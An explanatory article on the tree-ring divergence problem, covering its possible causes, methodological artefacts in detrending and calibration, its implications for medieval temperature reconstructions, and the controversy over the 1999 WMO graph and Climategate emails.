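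Regional comparisons give mixed support to the light hypothesis. *Beyond maximum density*, a study of Scots pine, cites reconstructions that diverged from temperature in western Scotland but not in the east, as the hypothesis predicts, because the west is cloudier. In northern Scandinavia, newer records follow the recent warming without divergence, as expected if light had returned. But researchers have traced the earlier divergence at Torneträsk to the methods used to process the rings, so returning light need not have played any part.

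Local pollution does not easily explain divergence on several continents. The University of Cambridge, announcing the Norilsk results, said the die-off there reached up to 100 kilometres. Dimming may also be uneven. Alpert, Kishcha and colleagues (2005), in *Global dimming or local dimming*, found it sharpest between 10°N and 40°N, near heavy industry and well south of most diverging forests. However, sunlight has also declined at thinly populated Arctic stations, and winds carry pollution north from lower latitudes. This evidence makes a regional loss of light credible, but it doesn't show that smelters caused it. Kirdyanov and colleagues note that greenhouse warming may also increase cloud at high latitudes, and that current models cannot reliably separate its effect from that of aerosols.

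Because so many influences changed together, almost any of them will correlate with a slow decline in growth. Recent work has not settled which one caused it. *Increasing atmospheric dryness reduces boreal forest tree growth* gives heat and dry air as a possible explanation.

Carbon isotopes could help distinguish drought from dimming, and Stine and Huybers recommend using them to trace past changes in light. Drought closes the pores in a tree's needles and raises the share of carbon-13 in its wood. Dim light slows photosynthesis while the pores can stay open, so the tree uses up less of the carbon dioxide inside its needles and the share of carbon-13 in its wood should fall. Researchers would have to correct for the burning of fossil fuels, which has lowered the share of carbon-13 in the air.

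## When the method creates the gap

Some of the divergence may have no cause in the forest, because researchers can lose part of a warming trend when they convert tree-ring measurements into temperatures. Calibration alone can cause this loss. With variance matching, a chronology that correlates with temperature at 0.7 recovers on average 70% of any temperature anomaly. If summers warm by 1.5 °C after the calibration years, the estimates rise by only about 1.05 °C. The remaining 0.45 °C looks like divergence, although the trees respond to warmth as they did before.

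The choice of trees, growth curves and temperature series can widen or close the gap. Researchers can measure the effect of each choice by processing the same wood in several ways.

### Nine new records from the Rocky Mountains

Kunz, Torbenson and colleagues (2026), in *Exorcizing Divergence in Tree-Ring Density Along the Rocky Mountains*, built nine new density chronologies from sites between 38°N and 69°N. Briffa's 1998 network covered the same mountains, but its series ended in 1983, before most of the recent warming, and typically came from 12 to 15 trees per site. Kunz and colleagues cored at least 50 living trees at each site, white spruce at the five northern sites and Engelmann spruce at the four southern ones. This gave them 93 to 113 density series per site, reaching 2020 or later.

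They scaled each chronology to temperature over 1893–1950, subtracted the measured temperatures, and calculated the trend in the difference from 1951 to 2020. A residual trend of −1 °C means that the tree-ring estimates fell by 1 °C relative to the measured temperatures over those seventy years.

The 1998 method, which used Hugershoff curves and a target season of April to September, still produces divergence when applied to new wood. By 2020 its estimates were more than 1 °C too low. The method was then changed one step at a time, and the table shows the residual trends against daily maximum temperatures.

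| Method | North (°C) | South (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 detrending, April–September | −1.49 | −1.14 |
| New detrending, April–September | −0.90 | −0.38 |
| New detrending, best season for each site | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| New detrending, sites merged into one regional composite, best season for the composite | −0.09 | slightly positive |

New detrending removed about 40% of the northern gap and two-thirds of the southern one. Choosing a season for each site then removed roughly two-thirds of the remaining gap in each region. These shares may depend partly on the order of the steps.

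The composite pools trees from all the sites in a region and compares them with regional temperatures. Pooling averages out effects specific to one site, such as a local cold snap, and in the north it raised the correlation with May–August temperature to 0.76. The composite tracked the measured temperatures even though the whole region had warmed faster than the areas immediately around the sites.

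That result is better than variance matching should give. A stable chronology with a correlation of 0.76 should still miss about a quarter of the warming, but this one missed very little. The trees may record slow changes more accurately than yearly ones, as several older reconstructions seem to. The new detrending may also have added some artificial upward trend.

### Growth curves that absorb the warming

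A growth curve is least reliable at the end of a series, where no later rings constrain it. Suppose a tree grows steadily for 70 years, then its growth rises evenly as the climate warms, reaching 30% above the old level in year 100. A straight line fitted to the whole series starts about 6% below the old level and ends about 15% above it. After a researcher subtracts that line, the last ring is only about 8 percentage points above the first, instead of 30.

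Melvin and Briffa call this error trend distortion. It is worst at the ends of chronologies, and the modern end covers some of the warmest years. D'Arrigo and colleagues suggest it may explain why their reconstruction with separate curves showed hardly any warming after 1970. Regional curves also produce end effects. Melvin (2004) traced some of these to differences in tree age and trunk diameter, and found them most serious in the most recent century. The error can also make recent estimates too high. Kunz and colleagues think detrending may explain why the 1998 network's estimates for the southern Rocky Mountains rise sharply just before the series end in 1983.

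For their new detrending, Kunz and colleagues used the signal-free method with a curve that could bend with the data but not slope upwards. This barely improved the yearly correlations with temperature, which makes sense because detrending mostly alters slow variation.

The ban on rising curves biases chronologies against downward trends, as the older fallback rules do. In a warming century, this bias helps a chronology match thermometer records, but it could also make the chronology exaggerate the warming.

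Detrending, the step that removes the effect of a tree's age from its ring measurements, created such a gap in the Harz mountains of northern Germany. *Warming-induced positive age trends challenge MXD detrending* (Esper, Büntgen and Torbenson, 2026) examines 92 density series from 46 Norway spruces near the top of the Brocken. Wood density usually falls slowly as a tree ages, but in these trees it rose, probably because of recent warming. If ageing alone would have lowered a tree's density by 5 units and warming raised it by 8, the density would rise by 3. A detrending curve that is free to slope upwards would follow that rise and remove all of it. A horizontal line would preserve the 3 units but miss the 5 that ageing offset. Only a curve that fell by 5 would recover the full effect of warming, and nobody can observe that curve directly.

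Esper and colleagues detrended the tree-ring data in six ways and scaled the results to temperature over 1870–1950. The table shows how far five of the smoothed chronologies were from measured April–September temperature in 2020.

| Detrending | Offset in 2020 (°C) |
|---|---|
| Hugershoff curves, allowed to rise | −1.38 |
| Signal-free curves, allowed to rise | −1.14 |
| Negative exponential curves, or a horizontal line where density rose | −0.68 |
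| Regional curve, using only rings formed at ages 50 to 140 | −0.52 |
| Signal-free curves, not allowed to rise | +0.60 |

The remaining chronology, which used a regional curve for all the rings, also showed less warming than was measured. Regional curves work poorly here because all the trees lived during the past two centuries, so the warming affects the curve that is supposed to represent age alone.

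The same forest can therefore show severe divergence or the opposite, depending on the software settings. Comparing year-to-year changes with thermometer records gives little help in choosing between the settings. When Esper and colleagues did this for 1921–2020, the correlations for all six methods lay between 0.786 and 0.789. With the trends left in, the chronology that overstated the warming had the highest correlation, 0.85, and would have been chosen on that basis alone, although the differences between methods were too small to rule out chance.

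### Which trees researchers core

Sampling can create a trend before any detrending begins. Slow-growing trees often live longer, so the oldest trees alive today tend to have grown slowly when young. Among trees that sprouted recently, only the fast growers are big enough to core. So comparing growth in 1800 with growth in 1990 partly means comparing slow trees with fast ones.

This bias can be very large. *Large apparent growth increases in boreal forests inferred from tree-rings* (2019) used data from 283,536 trees in Quebec, the largest single tree-ring dataset in the world. A straightforward reconstruction for black spruce showed yearly growth rising from about 0.5 millimetres in 1800 to about 2.5 in 1990. Duchesne, Houle and colleagues conclude that sampling bias produced this apparent increase. Because this kind of bias makes recent growth look too strong, it would tend to hide divergence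 in ring width rather than cause it.

Researchers looking for a long temperature record often core only the oldest trees at a site, which may not represent the rest of the stand. Kunz and colleagues deliberately included young trees, some less than 50 years old. For comparison, they also built chronologies from only the oldest series at each site, using as many series as the nearest site in the 1998 network. The full samples correlated slightly better with temperature. From 1984 to 2020, using all the trees weakened the negative residual trend in the north, from −0.97 to −0.86 °C, but strengthened it in the south, from −0.66 to −0.74 °C.

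Kunz and colleagues say that large samples of mixed age help reduce divergence, but their own figures support this much less than they support detrending and season. Young trees also supply short series, which worsens the segment length curse. At Twelvemile Summit in Alaska, the average series covers only 73 years.

Location may have mattered more than age. Most of the northern sites in the 1998 network were 221 to 822 metres lower than the new ones, and so probably 1 to 5 °C warmer in summer. Temperature probably limited growth less at these lower sites. Between 1951 and 1983, their typical error was 0.66 °C, compared with 0.32 °C for the new chronologies. However, those years were also the last ones in the older series, so end effects could have contributed to the larger error.

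### Which temperature the trees should match

Briffa's team used April to September everywhere because they needed one season for the whole hemisphere. In the Rocky Mountains, the best-matching season varied by site. It was May to August at the three northernmost sites and Baker Lake in Montana, July and August at three others, and August alone at the two southernmost, Pikes Peak and Mount Belknap. At Mount Belknap, the correlation of yearly changes was 0.40 for April to September and 0.64 for August. Months that hardly affect wood density add noise to the target, and they may have warmed at a different rate.

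The size of the gap also depends on whether tree growth is compared with daytime or nighttime temperatures, because the two have not warmed together. *Exploring potential drivers of divergence in tree-ring based temperature reconstructions* (Kunz, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) examines white spruce at two sites in Canada's Yukon, North Klondike River and Canyon Lake. Nights there warmed throughout the twentieth century, while daytime maximum temperatures stayed level until the 1970s and then rose sharply. From the 1940s to the 1980s, the trees appear to lag well behind nighttime temperatures but much less behind daytime ones.

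| May–August temperature | Correlation with density, North Klondike River | Correlation with density, Canyon Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Daily maximum | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Daily mean | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Daily minimum | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Maximum temperature also gave the flattest residual trend at both sites. But the typical error in degrees was smallest with mean temperature, so the best target depends on how a researcher scores the results. The choice of target mattered less across the Rocky Mountains. With the 1998 detrending, switching from mean to maximum temperature reduced the typical error from 0.72 to 0.70 °C in the north and from 0.81 to 0.74 °C in the south.

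Thermometer records can also differ from each other. Few stations operate in the Yukon, so researchers use gridded datasets, which estimate temperatures between stations. After 1990, the yearly temperatures in two of the most widely used datasets, from Berkeley Earth and the Climatic Research Unit, repeatedly differed by more than 0.5 °C. At Canyon Lake, the Climatic Research Unit's version shows so little recent warming that the trees' residual trend becomes positive. In the Berkeley version, the trees lag behind the measured warming, although this version matches them better from year to year.

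A cold spell in August 1959 shows how a thermometer dataset can make tree rings appear to track year-to-year temperature less well. Several frosty nights around Dawson stopped latewood growth early, and the trees at North Klondike River formed a ring more than four standard deviations less dense than average. Stations further south-west had normal or warm weather. The Climatic Research Unit's method probably gave those stations more influence, and its May–August temperature for the site was 0.6 °C higher than Berkeley's. The correlation between the Unit's temperatures and the trees then dropped in the 31-year windows around that summer. Many of the south-western stations date from the building of the Alaska Highway in the early 1940s, so the match was weaker when the region had the most thermometers.

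The trees themselves can also produce an outlier year. At dry Canyon Lake, only 52 millimetres of rain and snow fell between March and July 1958, and the summer temperature estimated from ring density was 2.7 °C too low. When Kunz and colleagues left that year out of their Yukon study, the mid-century drop in the correlation between density and temperature disappeared. This is a good reason to check for outliers before treating a drop in a moving correlation as a lasting change in the forest.

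### A matching trend with a weaker yearly link

Drought had a more lasting effect in the southern Rocky Mountains. There, the new methods almost eliminated the difference in trend, but the year-to-year agreement between density and temperature weakened from the 1960s onward. In the southern composite, the correlation was too weak to rule out chance during parts of the 1980s and 1990s. It weakened fairly evenly across all the warm months, so a shift in the trees' growing season does not explain the decline.

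The largest errors coincided with droughts around 1960, in the 1980s and in the 2000s, when temperatures estimated from density were too low. Kunz and colleagues also compared the errors with a soil moisture index and found a much stronger and more widespread relation in 1961–2020 than in 1901–1960. Dry soil early in the season may leave a tree with too little sugar to build thick cell walls later, even if August is warm.

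This is the reverse of what Briffa's team found across the northern network, where the trees still tracked temperature from year to year but no longer followed its trend. Kunz and colleagues suggest that warming could raise density overall while making the trees less sensitive to individual summers, because the climate that limits tree growth has moved uphill from them. That is possible, but the trend match is less reliable than it looks in the table of residual trends, because two series that both rose after 1950 can agree by accident. Choosing site-specific seasons cut the southern residual trend by two-thirds but lowered the typical error in the smoothed series only from 0.37 to 0.36 °C.

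### Measuring the last few cells

A laboratory's equipment can also change the long-term trend. In *Resolution and Frequency-Dependent Climate Signals in an Arctic Tree-Ring Temperature Reconstruction*, Edwards, Anchukaitis and colleagues (2025) measured about 14.85 million cells in 57 white spruces from Alaska's Firth River. They calculated density in bands across each ring and recorded the densest band, then repeated this with bands between 0.01 and 0.1 millimetres wide to imitate instruments of different resolution.

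Latewood in these trees averages only 0.035 millimetres across. In 96% of the rings it is narrower than 0.08 millimetres, a typical resolution for conventional density measurements. At that resolution, the measurement includes some of the less dense earlywood, which lowers the result, most of all in narrow rings. Measured density then partly follows ring width, which is a poor temperature record in this region. If rings narrow over several decades, measured density will fall even if the density of the densest cells stays the same, and this could look like divergence.

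The finest measurements correlated at 0.81 with temperature from mid-July to mid-August over 1950–2021, and Edwards and colleagues report that these measurements reproduced the recent trend. The coarse measurements tracked slow temperature changes less well, though the period is too short to establish this statistically. Resolution also affected estimates of the average temperature in these weeks between 1150 and 1850. The finest measurements gave 7.3 °C, the coarse ones 8.5 °C, and an older conventional density record 8.7 °C.

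The Firth River evidence is a limited test of divergence because calibration began only in 1950, so it can't show whether the relation before 1950 continued afterwards. Edwards and colleagues also searched every window of 1 to 91 days for the highest correlation, without first removing the trends. A fit to 1950–1985 predicted 1986–2021 with a coefficient of efficiency of 0.31, which is better than using the 1986–2021 average as the prediction, but a fit to 1986–2021 predicted 1950–1985 with a coefficient of 0.72.

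Measurement had a similar effect in the Yukon, where Kunz and colleagues compared X-ray density with reflected blue light in wood from the same trees. Over 1901–2021, the correlations with May–August maximum temperature at the two sites were 0.63 and 0.61 for density, and 0.47 and 0.49 for blue light. Blue light also fell further behind the warming. Kunz and colleagues think narrowing rings and coarse resolution may be responsible. If they are right, two laboratories using different methods could report different amounts of divergence from the same piece of wood.

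### Fifteen teams with the same rings

Independent teams differ in all their choices at once, whereas individual studies vary one choice at a time. *The influence of decision-making in tree ring-based climate reconstructions* reports a double-blind experiment in which 15 experienced groups received the same nine ring-width datasets and were each asked to produce the best possible record of northern summer temperature over the past two thousand years.

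Nine groups used all nine datasets, five groups used seven of them, and one group used five. Eleven groups targeted June to August, and the others targeted windows of two or five months. No two groups used exactly the same temperature series. Most groups used some form of regional curve, but two fitted separate curves to individual trees.

The groups disagreed about whether the recent divergence existed. Three reconstructions followed the measured warming after 1990 very well, three were only slightly too cool during the 1990s, and another three were about 0.4 °C too cold in that decade. All the groups used the same trees, so the researchers' choices must account for the difference. Some of those choices concerned the thermometer data, so the spread does not measure the effect of ring processing alone.

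A good fit to recent temperatures did not mean a better reconstruction. One of the three groups whose reconstructions matched the warming had spliced thermometer readings into its record, which guaranteed agreement. That group and another of the three had fitted separate curves to individual trees, so their reconstructions probably understate slow changes in earlier centuries. The study therefore warns against choosing a detrending method by its calibration scores alone. It recommends publishing a range of reconstructions and treats the average of all 15 as the most robust estimate, although averaging won't remove an error that most of the groups share.

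The choice of region may be one such error. Many of the mid-latitude trees grow where recent warming has been relatively mild, but researchers calibrated them against temperatures for much larger areas. Temperatures estimated from the rings would then fall below those measured across the larger area, which would appear as divergence even if every tree followed its local temperature perfectly.

### Adjusting the method until the gap closes

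With so many options, researchers who expect rings and thermometers to agree can probably find a combination that gives that result. The thermometer record is then no longer an independent test, because they used it to choose the method. In the Harz study, Esper and colleagues warn that selecting the best-fitting version from many makes the proxy less independent and the stated uncertainty too small.

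Two analyses of the same wood show how much the choice of method can change the apparent divergence. North Klondike River and Canyon Lake are among the nine Rocky Mountain sites, and both studies used the same 100 density series from each. In 2025 the researchers concluded that these trees had a limited ability to capture modern warming, even with the best detrending and temperature series they tried. In 2026 the researchers merged these trees with those from three other sites, compared them with temperatures across the whole region, and found almost no divergence in the northern trees. The later analysis may well be better, since it used more data.

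Kunz and colleagues answer part of this worry well. They chose each site's season by correlating year-to-year changes rather than the original series. Warming spread over seventy years adds almost nothing to any single yearly change, so a season could not be chosen because its long-term trend resembled that of the trees. The selection therefore did not guarantee the better match in trend.

The reply does not cover the detrending, which removed more of the southern gap than the choice of season did. Kunz and colleagues adopted a method that earlier studies in the region had used successfully, including the Yukon study, which tried five methods and preferred this one partly because it followed the measured warming best. The thermometer trend therefore influenced their choice indirectly, and at two of the same sites.

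Switching to a shorter target season can also close a gap through scaling alone, even if yearly correlations determined which month to use. Variance matching multiplies a chronology by the standard deviation of its target, and temperature varies more from year to year in a single month than in a six-month average. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.7 °C for April to September and 1.2 °C for August, and that both warmed by 1.2 °C. A chronology that rose by one standard deviation would fall 0.5 °C short of the warming in the longer season but match the warming in August exactly. A fairer test would compare how well the selected season and others of the same length close the gap.

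Some of the gap against the 1998 season also reflects a real change in the trees. In the northern Rocky Mountains, the correlation between ring density and spring and early-summer temperatures fell from the first half of the record to the second, while the correlation with July and August temperatures held steady or rose. Calibrating against only July and August improves the recent fit but leaves out the earlier relation with spring and early summer. If spring warmth also affected density in 1700, a cold April that year could appear in the reconstruction as a cold July.

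Researchers can reduce the risk of circular reasoning by choosing methods for reasons other than how well the results match recent warming. For the Firth River, Edwards and colleagues chose a signal-free regional curve because it was the least biased option in earlier tests with simulated density data. Researchers could also choose the season and detrending method using only the years before 1950, then apply them unchanged to the later decades and to forests that played no part in the choice.

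The Rocky Mountains are also a relatively mild case. In the 1998 network, divergence was weaker in western North America than in the far north of Siberia, where the gap was largest. Better methods appear to remove most of the trend divergence from carefully chosen North American sites, but they may not do the same in Siberia.

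## What the break does to estimates of past climate

Reconstructions of the past thousand years rely heavily on northern trees. Divergence biases any calibration that includes recent decades, and it raises the possibility that trees also failed to record warm periods before thermometers existed.

### Fitting across the diverging decades

Suppose a chronology rises by 10 units for each degree of summer warming until 1960, then stays level while the summers keep warming. The table compares two calibrations by inverse regression, one using only the years to 1960 and the other using the whole century. The last row covers a medieval period whose true temperature a researcher would not know.

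| Period | True anomaly (°C) | Ring index | Estimate, fit to 1960 (°C) | Estimate, fit to 2000 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–1920 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 | −0.04 |
| 1921–1940 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 1941–1960 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.59 |
| 1961–1980 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.59 |
| 1981–2000 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.59 |
| Medieval | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.74 |

The longer fit is wrong because an index of 4 now corresponds to temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 °C. The fitted line therefore has a slope of 0.16 °C per unit of growth instead of 0.10. It overestimates medieval warmth by 0.24 °C and underestimates the century's warming, giving about 0.6 °C instead of 0.8. The medieval period was 0.3 °C cooler than the last twenty years, but the estimates make it warmer.

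Ending the calibration in 1960 corrects the medieval estimate. But the tree-ring estimate for the last twenty years is still only 0.4 °C, so researchers can rank the two periods correctly only by comparing medieval tree-ring estimates with modern thermometer readings.

The bias is different if growth falls after the break. With an index of 0, 2, 4, 2 and 0 over the five periods, the fitted line is flat, so the estimate for every past year is the calibration average of 0.4 °C. That is slightly too cool for the medieval period and much too warm for a cold century.

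Briffa and colleagues warned in 1998 that divergence might have raised average past temperatures in some published reconstructions, mainly those meant to show slow change. They checked their own earlier work and found no sign of this bias. D'Arrigo and colleagues recommend checking for this bias in the errors left over after a fit.

### Whether medieval trees missed warmth too

Careful calibration can avoid that bias, but it can't show whether the relation between rings and temperature also broke down in some earlier warm period. If it did, summers around the year 1000 could have been as hot as today's even if a chronology shows only mild warmth then.

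The risk depends on what caused the break. Industrial pollution could not have affected medieval trees, but heat could have caused a break in any century that was warm enough. If growth follows an inverted U as temperature rises, as D'Arrigo's team proposed for spruces in the Yukon, the hottest summers would leave narrow rings like those from cool summers. Climate Audit's *GHCN Adjusted Data Isn't Good Enough for D'Arrigo et al* (2007), a post on a blog critical of these reconstructions, accepts the inverted U as plausible.

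The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) acknowledged the same risk in its 2007 assessment, noting that if trees at some sites had passed a heat threshold, they would be equally limited as records of earlier warm periods. It found no consensus on the question and added that most of the sites lacked the recent tree-ring data needed to investigate it. A reader quoted that passage in Climate Audit's *More on the Divergence Problem* (2007) and called for the proxies to be brought up to date.

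A year earlier, the National Research Council had raised the concern that divergence undermines the uniformity assumption. It considered the uncertainties before about 1600 too large to tell whether tree rings had diverged from other proxies then. Wilson and colleagues quote its advice to always regard the early period of large-scale reconstructions as "murky".

### Northern trees against southern trees

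Researchers have no medieval thermometer readings, but they can compare tree-ring records from different regions. Modern divergence occurs mainly in northern trees, so a similar episode in the past should have made northern records differ from southern ones.

Cook, Esper and D'Arrigo (2004), in *Extra-tropical Northern Hemisphere land temperature variability over the past 1000 years*, looked for a separation between northern and southern trees in a set of 14 ring-width sites where only the northern ones showed the recent downturn. When smoothed over 50 years, ring widths at the eight northern and six southern sites followed broadly the same course from 1200 to 1950, then clearly separated. Cook and colleagues saw no earlier split and took that as evidence of a human cause, but acknowledged that nobody knows for certain whether trees had lost sensitivity before.

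The test is weakest for the medieval period, where it matters most. Only six to ten of the sites have data before 1200. Cook and colleagues also divided the trees by the shape of their age trend, which gave two reasonably independent chronologies. The two correlated at 0.52 from 1200 to 1990, but at only 0.08 before 1200. Cook and colleagues thought the most likely reason was the shortage of sites and samples. When separate groups of trees agree this poorly, a real medieval divergence could easily go unnoticed.

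The recent split may also look larger than it was. D'Arrigo and colleagues point out that extra carbon dioxide may have boosted growth at some of the southern sites, although the evidence for this is very uncertain. Detrending errors at the ends of the series could also have exaggerated the split.

Even with plenty of medieval wood, the comparison could detect only a failure that affected one group more than the other. If medieval heat had dried out mountain trees in the south as well as forests in the north, both groups would have under-recorded it together. Smoothing over 50 years would also weaken the trace of a failure that lasted only two or three decades.

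In the reconstruction by Cook and colleagues, the warmest period before the twentieth century came around the year 1000, and measured temperatures up to 2000 exceeded it by about 0.3 °C. This margin does not account for the uncertainty in either record. The recent temperatures come from thermometers because the tree-ring estimates showed less warming than was measured from about 1982. If the medieval estimates were only 0.3 °C too low, the margin would disappear, and several modern reconstructions underestimated warming by nearly 0.2 °C between 1970 and 1992 alone. The north–south test makes an error of 0.3 °C less likely, but six to ten sites are too few to rule it out.

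### Leaving out the diverging decades

The simplest repair is to end the calibration before the trees diverge. D'Arrigo and colleagues give several examples. Researchers calibrated wood density from Alaska's Seward Peninsula over the period 1909–1950 and ended the reconstruction in 1970. Others stopped at 1970 for larches on the Taymyr Peninsula in Siberia, and at 1961 for cypresses in central Japan.

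Calibrating only on years up to 1960 removes the bias in the last column of the table, but the trees can no longer be used to compare recent warmth with medieval warmth. It also excludes the warmest years on record, so any medieval summer warmer than those before 1960 lies outside the tested range. Fewer years remain for verification as well. By the National Research Council's rough rule, the years 1881 to 1960 contain about 16 independent pieces of information on changes of a decade or longer, so withholding half for the test leaves about eight to verify against.

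Shortening the record also inflates the verification scores, because RE and CE calculated only on years before 1960 don't reflect a failure that began in 1960. Readers who see good scores need to know that the researcher left out later years because the trees no longer tracked temperature well.

Truncating a tree-ring record makes sense if the divergence has a recent human cause, because medieval trees would not have experienced it. A researcher who truncates for that reason is assuming that medieval trees did not diverge in the same way, and the assumption cannot be tested with verification scores. Wilson and colleagues therefore recommend truncating a record when researchers can trace its divergence to human influences such as pollution. Where drying has weakened the trees' response to temperature, they advise using the trees cautiously or not at all, because nobody can tell whether drying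 had the same effect in the past.

### Correcting the rings

Researchers can instead keep the recent decades and adjust the tree-ring values to remove the drift. In 1992 Keith Briffa and others did something similar with pines from Torneträsk in northern Sweden, where wood density had declined relative to ring width. They raised the long-term trend in the density series from 1750 onwards to match ring width, conjecturing that ring width was right.

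Briffa later called this adjustment a "bodge" in a private email. *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010), an inquiry into the conduct of British climate researchers, found nothing underhand in it, because the 1992 paper described it fully. The inquiry also reported that later work confirmed the conjecture by tracing the mismatch to the detrending.

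The same correction would have done harm at Alaska's Firth River, where the ring width of spruces stopped following summer temperature after 1950 but their density continued to follow it. Adjusting density to match ring width would have made the better measure less accurate. Also, once a researcher has adjusted one series to match another, their agreement is no longer evidence that either is right.

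### Keeping only the trees that still follow temperature

Wilson and colleagues tried a third repair by combining their fifteen tree-ring records that showed no recent divergence from local temperature into a single reconstruction for the hemisphere from 1750 to 2000. The published version gives warming of 0.22 °C per decade for 1970 to 1995, against a measured 0.29 °C, in addition to the earlier comparison of 0.18 with 0.32 °C for 1970 to 2000. The reconstruction came closer to the measured warming than earlier ones had, and its warmest decade was 1989 to 1998.

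A second version of the exercise replaced the trees with an average of thermometer data from the same fifteen regions, mostly from the summer months to which those trees respond. This average warmed by 0.19 °C per decade from 1970 to 2000, again well short of the hemisphere's 0.32 °C. Most of the remaining gap therefore probably comes from the choice of places and season, rather than from trees failing to track temperature.

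However, the reconstruction is fragile. When Wilson and colleagues removed the four records with the weakest or most negative relation to hemispheric temperature, the warming it showed from 1970 to 2000 fell by about a third. Only six of the fifteen records reach 1999, and with those six the reconstruction explains 12% of the year-to-year variation in temperature, compared with 25% with all fifteen.

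Choosing sites by how well they match recent temperatures risks the same circular reasoning as sorting trees within a site, because some chronologies that drifted at random would match by luck. The discarded sites also show how often trees of this kind fail to track temperature.

Wilson and colleagues can partly defend their reconstruction because they chose each record by its fit to local temperature, which did not guarantee that the result would match hemispheric temperature. The reconstruction also correlates at 0.75 or higher with four earlier ones over 1750–1992, although it shares no tree-ring data with them.

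Selecting sites where growth still follows temperature has one advantage for estimating medieval warmth. If a site's good fit in today's summers is not luck, warmth at this level does not break the relation there, and the trees should also have recorded medieval summers up to that level. Wilson and colleagues could not compare medieval summers with today's because their reconstruction begins in 1750.

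### Measuring cell walls directly

Measuring the wood better is a more promising repair. In *Fennoscandian tree-ring anatomy shows a warmer modern than medieval climate*, Björklund, Seftigen and colleagues (2023) used 188 living and dead Scots pines from northern Sweden and Finland. Some of the dead trees had lain in lake mud for centuries. The researchers cut the wood into slices 12 to 15 thousandths of a millimetre thick, stained and photographed them, and used software to measure about 50 million cells. For each year, they subtracted the thickness of the thinnest earlywood cell walls from that of the thickest latewood cell walls.

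The resulting record covers 850 to 2019 and follows the recent warming closely. The researchers tested whether the result depended on particular trees by drawing 100 random subsets with up to 15 trees in each year. The subsets explained 71–79% of the variation in May-to-August temperature. The next table compares the new record with an X-ray density record from the same region, which they matched to June-to-August temperature.

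| Share of temperature variation explained | Cell walls | X-ray density |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1899 | 81% | 63% |
| 1900–1959 | 73% | 66% |
| 1960 to the end of the record | 74% | 57% |

The cell-wall record agrees with temperature as well after 1960 as before. It also gave almost the same result without detrending, so the usual dispute over growth curves matters much less here. Crown damage in the winter and spring of 1902–1903, which left the pines with extremely narrow rings for several years, suggests why the X-ray record does worse. Cell walls continued to follow temperature in those years, but X-ray density made the summers look too cool, probably because the instrument could not resolve such thin bands of latewood.

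The two records disagree most about the medieval period. The X-ray record shows exceptional warmth from 850 to 1100 and only moderate warmth in recent decades, while the cell-wall record shows a mildly warm medieval period and a much warmer present. The hundred warmest summers fall disproportionately in medieval times in the X-ray record and in the past century in the cell-wall record.

These pines still form thicker cell walls in warmer summers today, so medieval summers as warm as recent ones should have left similarly thick walls, but the researchers found few. A simple heat threshold can't explain the difference between the two periods in these trees, though something unrelated to heat may have thinned the medieval walls.

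Björklund and colleagues concede that better measurement and slightly different samples do not easily explain such a large disagreement with the X-ray record. They chose their wall measure because it performed best among several, though they report that the alternatives carried almost identical temperature signals. The record depends on only 20 to 30 trees per year for most of its length.

The case for the cell-wall record also draws on eleven climate models, which likewise simulate a moderate medieval period and a much warmer present in this region. In the University of Gothenburg announcement *Tree rings reveal warmest climate in 1200 years*, Björklund describes the models and the trees as two independent accounts. That is fair as long as their agreement isn't counted twice. If matching the models is a reason to prefer the cell-wall record, the match is weaker evidence that the models are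 right.

The correction could extend well beyond Scandinavia. Large-scale reconstructions, such as *Last millennium Northern Hemisphere summer temperatures from tree rings* (Wilson, Anchukaitis and colleagues), regularly include the X-ray data. If the cell-wall record is right, these data make medieval summers too warm and recent summers too cool in those reconstructions as well. The conference abstract *Fennoscandian AND Yamalian tree-ring anatomy shows a warmer modern than medieval climate* (Björklund, Seftigen and colleagues, 2024) extends the finding to Yamal in north-western Siberia.

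### The 1999 cover graph

Specialists knew about divergence from the late 1990s, but some of the public saw a graph that left it out. The graph appeared on the cover of the World Meteorological Organization's annual climate statement for 1999 (WMO 2000) and showed three reconstructions of the past thousand years. Phil Jones of the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia prepared it, and one of the curves came from Briffa's tree-ring work.

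That curve should have turned down after 1960, but Jones removed the tree-ring values from that point and continued the line with thermometer readings. The caption attributed the temperatures to tree rings and other natural records, "along with historical and long instrumental records". It did not explain that thermometer data had replaced part of a tree-ring series, or why.

The graph's smoothing made the join even harder to see. Each point on the curves summarises about 50 years, so with a simple moving average, thermometer readings from 1961 would have affected the line from about 1936. Smoothing near the end of any series also requires an assumption about the years beyond it. Skeptical Science's *Tree-ring proxies and the divergence problem*, which defends the reconstructions for years before 1960, quotes a critic's complaint about this step. The complaint is reasonable when the values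 added beyond the end of a tree-ring series come from thermometers, because they pull the end of the curve towards the record it is supposed to match independently.

Leaving out the decline deprived readers of evidence they needed to decide how far to trust the same curve for the year 1000. The years after 1960 were the clearest case in which tree rings failed to match thermometer readings, but on the cover the two appeared to agree.

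The matter became public in November 2009, when someone released about 1,000 of the unit's emails without permission. WeatherWatch's *Climategate review clears scientists of dishonesty* quotes one in which Jones described using "Mike's Nature trick" of adding "the real temps" to each series "to hide the decline". The decline was in the tree-ring estimates, while measured temperatures had risen, but many people took the email as a confession that temperatures had fallen. Jones told the inquiry that "trick" meant only the best way of doing something.

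The University of East Anglia commissioned that inquiry from a team led by Muir Russell, a former civil servant. The team found the graph "misleading" because it did not show that one series stopped at 1960 or make clear that thermometer data had been joined to the proxies. They did not object to truncating or joining series as such, but said the graph, caption or text should have explained both steps. They took the graph seriously partly because it had become famous and the IPCC had used a similar one in its 2001 report.

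On the wider accusations, they concluded that the researchers' rigour and honesty were not in doubt. They found that divergence was openly discussed in the scientific literature, including the unit's own papers, and judged that the IPCC's 2007 report had not presented the tree-ring data misleadingly. They also criticised a consistent failure to be open. For the Yamal trees, for example, readers could not easily see that the number of cores fell sharply in the most recent years, because the owners of the raw data did not archive them until 2009.

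According to The Independent, Geoffrey Boulton, a member of the review team, said there had been no intention to mislead, because the document explained the true position elsewhere. That is hard to reconcile with the team's own finding that neither the caption nor the text had made the two steps plain. The 1998 papers are a better defence of the researchers' honesty, since Briffa and Jones had both signed a paper that described the decline openly, though few people who saw the cover would have read it.

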